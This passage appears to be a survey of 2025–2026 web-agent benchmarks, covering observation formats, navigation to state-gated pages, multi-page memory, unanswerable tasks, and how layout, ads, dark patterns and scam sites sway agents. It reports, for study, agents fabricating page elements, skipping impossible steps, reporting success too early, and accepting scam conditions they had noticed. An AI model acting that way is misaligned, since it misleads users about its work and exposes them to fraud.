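None of the four formats includes sound. In WebArena-Pro, the agent can request a transcript or still frames from a video. The harness may insert the transcript into the accessibility tree. Kerboua and colleagues identified 43 tasks that an agent can't solve from titles and thumbnails alone. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14.0% of these tasks without the transcript and frame tools and 48.8% with them.

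### Full HTML against the accessibility tree

Designers have usually tried to shorten what the model reads, partly because early models couldn't take in a whole page of HTML. In *Read More, Think More* (April 2026), Enomoto and colleagues tested whether shortening the input still makes sense.

They used 330 WorkArena tasks, made up of ten versions each of 33 task types, such as filling in forms, sorting lists and ordering items. All the tasks run on ServiceNow, a platform for workplace software. The agent named elements by ID in every condition and had at most 15 steps. The HTML included CSS information about layout, so it was more detailed than the page's HTML alone. These are some of the success rates:

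| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small thinking budget | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | no image input |
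| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | no image input |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | no image input |

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that stronger models do better with HTML and weaker ones with the tree. With 330 tasks, a simple 95% interval for each difference extends about seven points either way. The gains for GPT-5.1 at high effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are well outside that range, as are the losses for gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-70B, but Qwen3-VL-235B's loss is not. Extra reasoning also seems to help models use HTML, since GPT-5.1 gained 17.5 points at high effort and 8.8 at low effort.

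"Stronger" is an imprecise label here, though, because the researchers treated proprietary models as strong and open models as weak. gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a large thinking budget scored almost the same on the tree, at 46.4% and 45.5%, but with HTML, Gemini's score was about twice as high. Gemini with a small budget did far worse than either on the tree and still improved with HTML. The ability to handle very long inputs may explain the results better than general capability does. Enomoto and colleagues suggest this is why o3-mini, a proprietary model, did worse with HTML.

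The gains also came from a narrow set of tasks. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 14.6-point improvement, 11.8 points came from filtering lists, or about 39 extra successes on 60 tasks. GPT-5.1 at high effort gained mostly on filtering and sorting, and did slightly worse on forms. This suggests the tree left out something specific that an agent needs for ServiceNow's lists. If so, the result might be quite different on another website, and Enomoto and colleagues didn't test one.

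(The breakdown by task type contains an error for at least one model. It gives Qwen3-VL-235B a loss of 33.6 points on catalogue orders, which make up only 27% of the benchmark.)

The researchers explain the result by layout. With HTML, agents less often tried to click something that lay underneath another element. The HTML included each element's z-index, a CSS number that determines which element is on top. The stronger models may have used it, but nobody tested this by removing the z-index. gpt-oss-20b more often named elements that didn't exist when given the longer input.

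The use of tags or indentation also affected scores. In the main experiment, the HTML had tags and the tree used indentation. When Enomoto and colleagues wrote the tree with tags too, GPT-5.1's score on it rose from 55.8% to 60.0%. When they wrote the HTML with indentation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on it fell from 56.7% to 48.2%, 2.7 points above its score on the tree. The direction of the difference between HTML and the tree held for all four models in this check, but its size depended partly on how the harness wrote out the same information.

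### The same components in four formats

*ComponentBench*, published in August 2026, is better suited to testing whether agents can see and operate a page, because its tasks require very little planning. It has 30 tasks for each of 97 types of interface component, such as date pickers, sliders and tables. In one task, the page has three similar small tables, and the agent has to filter the invoice table to show late payments in euros. A person needs a median of two steps per task, and the agent is allowed 20. A program then checks the component's final state.

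GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task specifications and Claude Code built the pages. A person then completed every task twice, which is a good way to catch tasks that don't work.

Guan and colleagues ran the tasks in four ways:

- In the accessibility-tree mode, the agent gets the tree and a screenshot, and names elements by ID.
- In the marks mode, it gets a marked screenshot and names elements by number.
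- In the pixel mode, it gets a plain screenshot and gives coordinates.
- In the Browser Use mode, a separate framework of that name supplies screenshots and information from the DOM, and can carry out up to four actions per step.

| Model | Tree and screenshot | Marks | Pixels | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
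| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |

Each score has a margin of error of less than two points. Three of the four modes share a harness and allow up to 20 actions. Browser Use allows up to 80, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

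These columns show how much trouble some models have clicking the right spot, but they don't compare text alone with pictures alone, because the tree mode includes a screenshot. GPT-5 mini lost 4.6 points when marks replaced the tree, and another 29.6 when it had to give coordinates on an unmarked screenshot. All three modes showed it the page, so its main problem was probably locating the right spot to click. That problem can't explain GPT-5.2's 13-point drop in WorldTravel, where the agent never clicks anything.

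GPT-5.4 did better with pixels than with the tree or the marks. A benchmark designer who adds marks to make a task easier might make it harder for a model that can already point accurately.

The best format also depends on how cluttered the page is. On pages with no clutter, GPT-5.4 scored 86.1% from pixels and 81.6% with the tree. With medium clutter, it scored 72.6% from pixels and 82.3% with the tree. Averaged across models, medium clutter lowered scores by 14.3 points in the pixel mode and 0.2 in the tree mode, evidently because the tree had already largely separated the controls from everything around them.

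Scores on date and time components, which an agent needs for the museum, followed the same general pattern, averaging 76.2% with the tree, 65.8% with marks and 59.4% from pixels. But on drag-and-drop tasks, agents did worst with marks, succeeding on 31.8%, compared with 57.4% from pixels and 72.1% with the tree. Perhaps the script failed to mark some things that a user can drag but not click, though Guan and colleagues don't say so.

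On a separate set of 912 harder tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5% with Browser Use and 60.9% from pixels. The gap was almost 24 points, compared with about 10 on the main set. These results may underestimate what models can do from pixels, because Guan and colleagues didn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's own computer-use software and the screenshots had no visible cursor.

Small models can do much worse from pictures than from HTML, and a site's design can matter more. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt three websites in six designs, mostly from different periods of the web, and kept the tasks and data the same. Depending on the design, Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 20.4% and 27.8% with HTML, and between 2.6% and 21.4% with marked screenshots. With plain screenshots it averaged only 0.6%, so the design hardly mattered.

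### Why a score has to name its format

An accessibility tree restores some of the labelling that using rendered pages is meant to remove. It separates buttons from decoration, names each one and may include its state. If the museum's developer has marked the 10:30 button as disabled, the tree contains a line much like `"available": false` in a database record. The benchmark still tests whether the agent can find the page and choose the right date, which a database table would not, but it no longer tests whether the agent can notice a grey button and work out what it means.

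Benchmark sites can also have cleaner trees than other websites. Kwon and Lee tested their system on WebArena partly because its trees are consistently good, and they note that quality varies on real sites. When they had a language model divide 21,967 real pages into regions and then check the result, only 2,052 pages passed, which they attribute mostly to the messiness of real websites. However, one bad region was enough to exclude a page, and the average page had about 25. If each region had the same, independent chance of passing, that chance would have been about 91%.

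Inputs called "accessibility trees" can differ in how much of the page they include. Kwon and Lee's system selects the relevant regions of a page and shows the model those in full, with a short description of each of the others. On WebArena, this cut GPT-5.1's average observation from 6,116 tokens to 4,302 and raised its success rate from 45.2% to 47.5%, though both inputs could reasonably be described as tree-based.

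The rest of the harness also matters. On WebArena-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% in a basic agent that supplied marked screenshots and the tree and let the model process audio and video directly. It scored 48.0% in OpenCode, a coding agent that operated the browser with different tools and used transcripts and still frames. Kerboua and colleagues warn that such differences can't generally be attributed to the model or the harness alone.

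One solution is to give every agent the same plain screenshot. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop, mobile and web applications, does this for its main results because not every application provides clean information about its structure. Screenshots make the input more uniform and leave out the structural information, but every task then also requires the agent to find the right place to click, so a model like GPT-5 mini could fail mostly because it misses the button.

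Researchers who publish a score should state whether the agent received HTML, an accessibility tree or neither, how the harness filtered the text, whether the agent received a screenshot, and whether it used element IDs or coordinates. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether an agent that booked the right slot recognized an unavailable one by its grey color or by the word "disabled" in the text.

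## Finding the page that holds the answer

An agent can use any of these formats only once it has the right page open. Many sites build that page only after a visitor chooses filters, dates and tabs. The museum's slots for 14 August, for example, don't appear while the calendar shows July. Navigation is therefore a search for both the right site and the right settings on it.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SGR-BENCH*, call this state-gated retrieval. They write W for the website and s for its retrieval state, meaning the current combination of filters, views, categories and scopes. V(W, s) is everything the site shows in that state, and E(a) is the evidence for answer a. The default state, s₀, doesn't show that evidence. The agent has to identify W and then find a series of states, s₁ to sₖ, such that

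E(a) ⊆ V(W, s₁) ∪ … ∪ V(W, sₖ).

The views the agent has opened by the end must together contain the evidence. In the hardest tasks, something in one view determines the next setting, so the agent can't plan all the settings in advance.

### One wrong search term

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes complaints about financial companies in a searchable database. One SGR-Bench task concerns complaints that mention medical matters or doctors. The agent has to:

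1. find the complaint database;
2. search it for `medical OR doctor`, which gives 585 complaints;
3. find the months in which these complaints peaked;
4. find the states and companies with the most of them;
5. put the results in a table.

Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for `medical bills OR doctors` instead and got 2,311 complaints. It completed all the remaining steps, but every field in its answer was wrong. The answer would still have looked reasonable because it came from the right database and had the right form. The total was the clearest clue to the error, but only for someone who already knew roughly what it should be.

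Gemini made this mistake in a query to an API and received clean data about the wrong complaints, so a structured interface wouldn't have prevented it.

*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on a shop's website. An agent using the Bengali version searched for the right product but skipped the price filter, then chose an item over the price limit. A function with a labelled `max_price` argument might have helped by reminding the agent of the limit as it wrote the query.

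### Right site, wrong settings

SGR-Bench, published in May 2026, has 100 tasks on 12 public data sources, including census data, water-quality records and a database of reptiles. The requests never include the site's name. Each answer is a table with prescribed columns, and half of the tables have four rows or fewer.

Li and colleagues score the tables with F1, which is 2C / (N_ref + N_ans). C is the number of correct entries, N_ref is the number of entries in the reference table, and N_ans is the number in the agent's answer, so both missing and surplus entries lower the score. An entry is a single field in item-F1 and a whole row in row-F1, where a row is correct only if all its fields are. If the reference table has two rows of five fields and the agent returns both rows with one wrong field in each, its item-F1 is 80% and its row-F1 is zero.

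GPT-5.5 had the best scores, with an item-F1 of 66.18% and a row-F1 of 43.37%. GLM-5.1 almost matched it on single fields, with an item-F1 of 65.64%, but its row-F1 was only 33.32%. All 11 systems together averaged 47.85% for item-F1 and 26.81% for row-F1.

The researchers then went through 156 failed runs by hand and labeled each one by the earliest error the agent couldn't recover from.

| Error | Failed runs | Mean item-F1 | Mean row-F1 |
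|---|---|---|---|
| Scope drift: the wrong set of records, such as the wrong region or period | 58 (37.2%) | 38.7% | 19.2% |
| Criterion mismatch: the wrong rule, definition or time window | 43 (27.6%) | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Replacing the task with an easier one | 16 (10.3%) | 31.4% | 22.3% |
| Errors in putting the final answer together | 16 (10.3%) | 58.5% | 26.4% |
| Misreading the page | 12 (7.7%) | 62.8% | 43.1% |
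| Losing a link between steps | 11 (7.1%) | 58.5% | 49.6% |

The first two types account for 64.7% of the failures, but they can be hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues class the complaints example as a criterion mismatch, although the wrong search term also produced the wrong set of records. The combined figure is therefore more reliable than the figure for either type.

They conclude that configuring a website is harder than finding it, but their choice of tasks may have exaggerated the difference. They discarded tasks on which a baseline model made no meaningful progress, and these probably included some where the model never found the site. The audit also covers only 22 tasks, each attempted by eight systems, so one awkward search term can cause up to eight failures.

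The audited agents had a search engine, a tool for fetching pages and a PDF reader, but no browser they could click in. SGR-Bench therefore tests whether an agent knows which settings it needs. It mostly doesn't test whether the agent can operate a calendar or a menu.

### Reaching the page and answering the question

*WebRetriever*, published in July 2026, does use a working browser. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, wrote 1,550 tasks for 800 live websites. Each attempt starts on the right site, and the agent may not use a search engine. This removes the problem of finding W and leaves the problem of finding s. The benchmark has three protocols:

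| Protocol | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1,000 | reach the target page | 37.1% |
| II | 1,000 | reach the target page with the help of a written manual | 45.2% |
| III | 100 | reach the page and return the answer | 21.0% |

Human reviewers judged these attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on all three protocols. One Protocol III task is to find the prerequisites of an algorithms course in MIT's 2021–2022 catalogue. An agent that opened another year's catalogue might find a list that looked just as plausible.

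Protocols I and II share only 550 tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Dong and colleagues therefore also gave agents manuals for the Protocol I tasks. Gemini's score, this time from an automated judge, rose from 40.9% to 49.2%. The gain is modest, given that a language model wrote each manual from a corrected, successful run of the same task. Even with directions to the page, the agent failed about half the time.

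Written steps helped even less in SGR-Bench. Half of its tasks describe the logic of the search, and the other half require the same information without that description. The steps raised average item-F1 by 1.9 points and slightly lowered row-F1. Knowing how a particular site works may be more useful than knowing the logic of the search, although the two benchmarks used different models and scores.

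Dong and colleagues also scored the Protocol III tasks without requiring the answer. Gemini succeeded on 43 of the 100 tasks when it only had to reach the page, and on 21 when it also had to extract the information. Dong and colleagues emphasise the 22 tasks on which Gemini reached the page but didn't extract the information, though it failed to reach the page on 57. Since Gemini started on the right site each time, those 57 failures happened within the site, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion.

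Dong and colleagues describe a failure in which the agent had to find Stephen Curry's scoring in his latest game. The figure was already on the screen, but the agent clicked on it in search of more detail. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) includes a case in which an agent reached an unfamiliar government site but couldn't find the subsection with the data.

Protocol III scores have since more than doubled. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) lists a result of 47% for Claude Opus 4.8. Han's own agent came second in a public challenge that used a different set of tasks. Changes to the harness raised its score from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100 over four submissions, all using Claude Opus 4.6, though some of the gain may be variation between runs on live sites.

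Several of Han's fixes concern filters that the model had chosen correctly but couldn't set. The browser draws the options of some dropdown menus outside the page, so they never appear in a screenshot. In one task, the model clicked the same menu nine times and then stopped. In another, it typed a stray formatting marker into the filter box of a statistics portal, which searched for the marker literally and found nothing. Some values appeared only when the mouse was over a chart. A benchmark would count all of these as failures to find the answer, though the model may have identified the right place to look.

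### The abilities behind each step

In *CAP* (August 2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues tried to list the abilities an agent needs to read and operate websites. They started from a widely used library of interface components and identified 64 types of action and 56 types of perception. Several apply to the museum's booking page, such as picking a date in a calendar, telling available dates from disabled ones and recognising a sold-out badge.

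An agent explored 108 live sites and recorded which of these abilities each site requires. Language models then combined the sites into tasks, and people checked each task by carrying it out. The 420 resulting tasks involve an average of three sites, seven actions and four perceptions.

In one of the longer tasks, the agent picks five science-fiction films on IMDb, collects comments on their narrative techniques from Letterboxd and looks for related novels on Goodreads. It then finds five academic papers on Semantic Scholar and videos about two of the films on YouTube. Xu and colleagues intend each site's output to feed the next step, so that an agent can't skip a step. But the search for papers doesn't depend on the films, because the request already includes the search terms.

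On 198 of the tasks, Manus had the highest success rate of eight agents, at 8.0%. Graduate students with an hour per task succeeded on 10.0%. A success requires every check to pass, and the students typically failed because they left out one requirement. The average partial score, which is more informative here, was 48.0% for an agent called Comet, 35.0% for the students and 23.0% for Manus. The commercial agents, including Comet and Manus, date from late 2025.

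Among the perception skills, agents did worst at reading values from charts (0%) and telling whether a section of a page was expanded (9.2%). Selecting a date range was among the hardest actions (11.0%). Models did far better on the date and time components in ComponentBench.

Part of the difference may come from how CAP checks actions. Its judge infers an agent's clicks from the final answer and the pages it cites, so an agent that set the dates correctly but forgot to report the result would lose the point. This also weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that perception is a bigger obstacle than action. Six of the eight agents scored between two and nine points lower on perception, but the scoring can't cleanly separate perception from action.

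### Carrying facts from page to page

Often no single page contains the whole answer. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 tasks, set on four of WebArena's sites, that test how well agents remember what they have seen. Some tasks require the agent to collect many facts from one page, such as all the review scores in a product category. Others require arithmetic, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. A third type spans several pages, such as reading a shop's pricing rules and then applying them on an order page.

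The best agent, which used GPT-5, completed 48.3% of the tasks. Eight students averaged 50.2% on a sample, with errors such as miscounting or missing an instruction. Miyai and colleagues also recorded whether agents visited the page they needed. These are the results for the shop and its management system:

| Model | Shop: reached page | Shop: completed task | Management: reached page | Management: completed task |
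|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 4.3% | 65.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 31.6% | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 43.6% | 73.5% | 61.4% |

On the shopping site, the three models were about equally good at reaching the page with the answer, but GPT-5 completed roughly ten times as many tasks as GPT-4o. GPT-5's failures included losing count of posts, answering before reaching the last page of results, and failing to apply a sort or filter. Miyai and colleagues offered GPT-5 a notepad on 169 memory-heavy tasks, but it didn't help, and GPT-5 used it on only 12.

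Those results are from 2025. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 longer tasks on live websites. For 90 of the tasks, a language model combined pieces of crowdworkers' browsing histories into longer requests. The researchers wrote another 30, and a language model generated the other 80 from human-written examples. Each task has about six requirements, which a language model judges separately. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement on 44.5% of tasks and met an average of 68.9% of requirements, taking about 81 steps per task.

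These two figures imply that Opus met about 44% of the requirements on the tasks it failed. It usually fell well short on those tasks instead of missing a single detail, as the students did in CAP. The averages don't show whether the agent forgot something early on, became stuck on one site or stopped too soon.

Some long tasks do little to test memory. In one of the easier Odysseys tasks, the agent has to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check the availability of a green casserole dish and find a video about installing a dishwasher part. It must remember the list of errands, but no fact from one site affects what it does on the next. Comparing the cost of leasing a car, buying a trailer to live in and renting a home is a better test, because the agent needs figures from three sites at once.

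*Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Chung and colleagues (2025) that agents fail mostly by getting stuck in loops and losing track of the goal, which suggests that running out of space for text isn't the main problem. In *VeriWeb* (2025), browser agents were good at locating relevant sources and most often failed by returning incomplete results.

### Tasks with no answer

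Some benchmarks include requests that nobody could fulfil. Monjur and colleagues follow WebArena in mixing ordinary tasks with impossible ones, for which the correct response is "N/A". In some of their impossible tasks, the agent gets a photograph of a product that the shop doesn't stock or a car that has already been sold.

If every task in a benchmark had an answer, an agent would lose nothing by guessing when it couldn't find one, but guessing can harm real users. If a user asks for a 10:30 slot that is sold out, the agent should say so rather than book 11:00. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that noticed a request was impossible and tried to complete it anyway. They invented page elements, filled in the wrong fields, skipped the impossible step or reported success too early.

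These tasks also test whether an agent searches thoroughly. An agent looking for a product can stop at the first match, but to establish that the shop doesn't stock it, the agent has to check everywhere the product might be. A correct "N/A" doesn't prove that the agent did this, because one that gave up after a single page would get the same mark. An agent that always gives up would fail the solvable tasks, so a score on the impossible tasks means little without the score on the solvable ones.

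The designer also has to be sure that the task is impossible. Miyai and colleagues point to a WebArena task that asks for the highest-rated product under $20 in a category. According to the reference answer, the task is impossible because the shop has no option to sort by rating and there are too many products. An agent found and bought a product with a 100% rating, and the benchmark marked it as a failure.

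### The same demands without a page

Each of these demands has a counterpart when the agent uses functions or a database, but some become much easier.

| Demand | On webpages | Through a structured interface | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the source | search and follow links | choose a function | telling similar functions apart |
| Set the state | operate calendars, menus and filters | write a query or fill in arguments | turning the request into the right values |
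| Read the value | read text, colours and charts | read a labelled field | knowing exactly what the field measures |
| See all the results | scroll and open further pages | request further batches, or query the whole table | noticing that more results exist |
| Combine facts | remember or note them between pages | join records in a query or keep earlier results | recognising the same thing under two names |
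| Recognise that there is no answer | rule out every relevant page | receive an empty result | telling a true absence from a faulty query |

The largest savings are in counting and collecting. If a forum's database has a table of posts with their scores and numbers of comments, the sum over the top 40 takes one query:

```
SELECT SUM(comments)
FROM (SELECT comments FROM posts
      ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 40) AS top_posts;
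```

The agent doesn't have to turn pages, keep count or do any arithmetic. If an API returned 20 posts at a time, the agent would have to do some of that work, requesting a second batch and adding up the results.

An empty result can be hard to interpret. It could mean that the museum has no slots left or that the agent misspelled the museum's name.

Matching records can be just as hard with clean data. In one SGR-Bench task, Kimi K2.5 had to follow Alzheimer's drug trials through three annual reviews. It found all three articles and extracted the right tables, but one drug's name had changed from AAVrh.10hAPOE2 to LX1001, and the agent's script failed to connect the two entries. The answer therefore left out the only trial that had moved to a new phase. Matching on the trial's registration number would have linked the entries, but the agent would have needed to do that whether it got the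 tables from webpages or from a database.

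## How layout, advertising and misleading content affect agents

A webpage usually contains a lot besides the information an agent needs. Suppose a museum's booking page sells three guided tours. The one at the top is labelled "Sponsored", another has a "Most popular" badge, and the third has a warning that only two places remain. Below them are unverified reviews and a pre-ticked box for a paid audio guide. Any of these might change what the agent books, even though the user's needs are the same. Pages can also contain text planted to redirect an agent towards someone else's goal, but researchers mostly study this as a separate security problem.

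Table-based benchmarks usually leave out layout, advertising and misleading content. TravelPlanner's records contain no advertisements, for example, so its scores can't show whether one would sway the agent. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the products the same and vary the page around them.

### Eight products in random order

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES to test how a page's layout and labels affect what an agent buys. The agent gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and has to choose one for a typical person with no particular requirements. For each of eight product categories, such as staplers and washing machines, a program makes 500 random versions of the page. It shuffles the products, assigns "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" tags at random, and raises or lowers the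 prices, ratings and review counts. Because the products are placed at random, if they sell better in the top row, the row must be the cause.

The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics. It gives product j on page i a utility Uᵢⱼ, which is a weighted sum of its position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses it is

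exp(Uᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uᵢₖ), summed over the eight products.

Anything that adds β to a product's utility multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row adds 1.224, which multiplies the odds by 3.4 and would raise a 10% chance to 27.4%. The table shows what several changes would do to a product that starts at 10%.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
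|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models penalized sponsored products only slightly. Advertisers often pay for a place near the top of the page, and the advantage of that position could still far outweigh the penalty.

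The best position on the page depended on the model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. The favoured position could also change when a model was updated. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, and its replacement favoured the top.

Telling the agents not to be influenced by position did little. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4, but their estimates suggest a modest one. Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by 3.5 without the instruction and 2.8 with it, and the difference between the underlying coefficients is more than three times its standard error. Adding that the user was price-sensitive had a bigger effect. The "Overall Pick" tag then made almost no difference to the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 or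 GPT-4.1, though both were still more likely to choose products in the top row.

The page probably influences agents most when the request is vague. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes a system that edits shop pages before the agent sees them, and its results are consistent with this. Simple nudges dominated the agents' choices when prices and ratings gave them no basis for choosing.

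Sellers can also influence agents through the text they write. In another ACES experiment, a language model rewrote one product's title in each category, using only the product's real features. The product's share of sales rose significantly in six of the 24 combinations of category and model, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

### Banners and sponsored hotels

In ACES, a sponsored product differs from the others only by a small tag. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) tested more conspicuous advertising on a mock hotel-booking site, with a banner for one hotel and a sponsored entry among the ordinary listings. Each agent attempted ten requests, most of them for a romantic holiday, ten times each. Over those 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each clicked the banner 59 times, OpenAI's Operator agent 47 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 29 times.

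These clicks don't show that the banner misled the agents. It offered a discount on a romantic Paris hotel that suited many of the requests and also appeared in the ordinary listings. Every version of the site had a banner, so the results can't show what the agents would have booked without one. When the user asked for something cheap, the agents nearly always chose a different hotel at €139 a night.

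Replacing the banner's text with an image that had a button on top reduced banner clicks to 27 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18 for GPT-4o but raised them to 47 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still often chose the hotel in the banner, through its ordinary listing. GPT-4o mostly switched to other hotels, although the hotels on offer were the same, and its clicks on sponsored entries rose from 12 to 44.

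*Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) found that agents on a copy of a news site ignored purely visual invitations to click. They clicked banners only when the page also had a labelled button or off-screen text for them to read. They also never scrolled beyond two screens, so nothing further down, whether an advertisement or a useful fact, could influence them.

### Designs meant to mislead

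Some pages use dark patterns, which are designs meant to get visitors to do things they don't want to do. Examples include insurance that the site has already added to the basket, a fake countdown, and a pair of buttons reading "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification".

*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) inserted deceptive designs into real shopping and booking sites as the pages loaded. Of the 29 people recruited for comparison, 25 believed the designs came from the sites themselves. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used generated pages and saved copies of real ones. Every agent completed at least 98.7% of tasks on clean versions of the generated pages, so the deceptive designs clearly caused the trouble. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced four purpose-built sites, together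 called TrickyArena, with 14 deceptive designs that the researchers could switch on or off.

| Test | Size | How often agents fell for the design | How often people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusBench | 313 tasks on 55 live sites, 5 agents | 32–38% | 33% |
| DECEPTICON, generated pages | 600 tasks, 6 agents | 60–79% | 31% |
| DECEPTICON, saved real pages | 100 tasks, 6 agents | 55–71% | 33% |
| TrickyArena, one design at a time | 88 scenarios, 6 agents | 12–72% | no human group |

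People fell for about a third of the deceptive designs in both SusBench and DECEPTICON. Agents did about as well as people in SusBench and far worse in DECEPTICON, even though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested in both. The designs probably account for much of this difference. Fake social proof, for example, worked on agents in 60–94% of DECEPTICON tasks but only about 7% of SusBench tasks. The SusBench example uses a false claim of popularity to promote a free trial that the user never asked for. DECEPTICON's version includes dubious product reviews, and an agent looking for a good product has some reason to consider reviews. No single percentage can therefore describe how easily webpages in general fool a model.

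More capable agents often did worse. In DECEPTICON, the misleading designs worked on the smallest version of Qwen-2.5-VL 38.5% of the time and on the largest 73.7%. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 37.6% to 71.2% as its reasoning allowance grew from 256 tokens to 16,384. With the small allowance, it dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing", but with the large one, it closed the pop-up and later took it as a hint that the air fryer was worth buying. More reasoning made no clear difference to OpenAI's o3.

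Weak agents may fall for fewer misleading designs partly because they fail before reaching them. An agent that never reaches the checkout can't pay for an unwanted warranty there, and Ersoy and colleagues saw failures like this in their recordings. But even among the TrickyArena runs that each agent completed, the Browser Use agent fell for the misleading design in about 77%, compared with 22% for WebArena's own agent. This comparison isn't quite fair either, since the weaker agent may have completed only the easier tasks.

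### Scam sites and newer models

The agents in those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested six newer models on 363 rebuilt scam websites and 53 legitimate ones. Each scam site shows a warning sign before the agent can pay or hand over information. One rental site, for example, asks for a $150 deposit and states that the money won't count towards the rent.

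GPT-5.6 Luna completed the final step on 11% of scam tasks, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35%, the highest. Every model completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so none avoided scams by refusing everything. These rates don't estimate how agents would fare against scams on the open web, because the researchers had to write the warning sign for about half of the sites.

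When asked only whether a site was legitimate, the same models recognised between 88% and 100% of the scams. They mostly had the necessary judgement but didn't always use it while carrying out a task. Some agents noticed a suspicious condition and then treated the user's request as permission to accept it. A one-sentence warning made them more careful, but they also completed fewer of the legitimate tasks. A test that only asked models to classify websites would have missed this problem.

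### Bad data without a page

A structured interface can also carry false or biased data, since a database can store fake reviews and an API can return paid results first. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with the eight products in a JSON list and no images, and the biases persisted. For Claude Sonnet 4, a product's odds of being chosen were about 7.5 times as high when it was first on the list as when it was last. The tags had larger effects in the list than on the page for all three models, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash penalized sponsored products slightly less. An "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 55.6% and 72.7%, depending on the model.

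The instructions changed along with the format, so that result doesn't mean JSON makes agents more biased. With the screenshot, the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing, whereas with the list it had to give the product's number first and a brief reason afterwards, so it may have thought less about the choice.

Fraud also works through text. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) created WandaPlan, which tests travel planners on roughly 300 requests, in *Is Your LLM-Based Multi-Agent a Reliable Real-World Planner?* The planner collects real hotels and flights from booking sites and converts them to text lists. A language model playing a scammer then mixes four real options with four invented ones, such as a half-price resort with free spa treatments and a suspicious booking link. A planner that ranked hotels at random would put a real one first half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on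 78% of requests, but GPT-4o did so on only 22%, apparently because the invented hotels looked like better value.

In WandaPlan's second test, fake customers criticise the planner's choices and recommend a fraudulent alternative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its original hotel and flight on 98% of requests with one fake customer and 28% with four. GPT-4o fell from 50% to zero. In the third test, a fake customer-service agent tries to persuade the planner to switch. After four rounds, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept both choices on 73% of requests. Both tests count every refusal to switch as a success, so a planner that ignored all new information would get a perfect score. ScamWorld guards against this by including legitimate sites.

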